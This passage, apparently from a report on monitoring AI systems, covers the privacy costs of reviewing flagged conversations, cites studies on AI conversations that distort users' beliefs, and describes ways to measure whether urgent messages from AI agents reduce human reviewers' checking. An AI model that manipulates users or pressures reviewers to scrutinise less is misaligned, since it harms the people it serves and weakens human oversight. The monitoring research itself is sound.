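### What monitoring costs in privacy

The conversations most worth monitoring are often the most private. In the Claude study, the potential for distortion was concentrated in relationships, health and similar subjects, where people may describe abuse or thoughts of suicide. If a detector flags a harmless conversation by mistake, a stranger can end up reading it. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read 9,990 harmless conversations if they read everything the first detector flagged, and about 500 if they read only those the second detector also flagged.

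Sharma and colleagues avoided much of this by using Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and describes each group without long quotations. They state that they viewed no user data without permission. Clio is a good way to learn how common a problem is, but it does not help the person in a particular conversation, because a company has to identify the bank's customer before it can warn her.

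To follow users over time, a company has to keep conversations for longer and link them to one person. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so to study trends over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Potential for distortion increased over that year, but relying on rated interactions made the trend harder to interpret, because the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

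Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict how far conversations had changed people's beliefs, with and without each person's demographic details and personality scores. This information clearly helped only one of the four. The result suggests there is little reason to build user profiles for monitoring, and a manipulative system could exploit them.

Monitoring an agent raises fewer privacy concerns when it writes to reviewers at work. Its messages to a software maintainer are often already public, and a company can log what its own payment agent sends to managers without reading anyone's personal conversations. Monitoring could therefore start with agents that need human approval, because it intrudes least there and a missed check may harm many people.

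### Measuring lost scrutiny

The methods described so far count features of the text, but the number of manipulative cues is a poor guide to their effect. Of the existing methods Shen and colleagues tested, the one partial exception was an overall rating of a conversation's persuasiveness, which correlated weakly (0.137) with the size of the change in belief. Even the best of the language models that predicted the change directly was off by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is too imprecise to determine whether a particular user has been misled.

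Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 0.048% of conversations, and had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because the method detects such cases only if the user mentions the belief or regret in the same conversation. For example, a customer who regrets a transfer is more likely to call the bank than to tell the assistant.

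User ratings would not reveal the problem either. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Monitoring that treated satisfaction as a sign of safety would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

To find out whether pressure reduces checking, a monitor needs to record checking. Some checks are observable, such as opening a cited source, asking for evidence, or running the tests before approving code. The time between a request and its approval is also useful, though a quick approval may just mean that the request was simple. A company could compare these measures after urgent messages and after calm ones about similar requests.

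For a firmer answer, a company could run the experiment proposed for code reviewers on its own staff. With their agreement, it would add harmless requests containing known errors to their ordinary work. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 faults after calm messages and 75 of 100 after urgent ones, cd would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.75, and the share of faults missed would have risen from 10% to 25%. Records of what the reviewers opened would show whether they had checked less often or less well. It would be unethical to feed ordinary customers false claims about their savings, so the company would have to rely mostly on the traces those customers leave.
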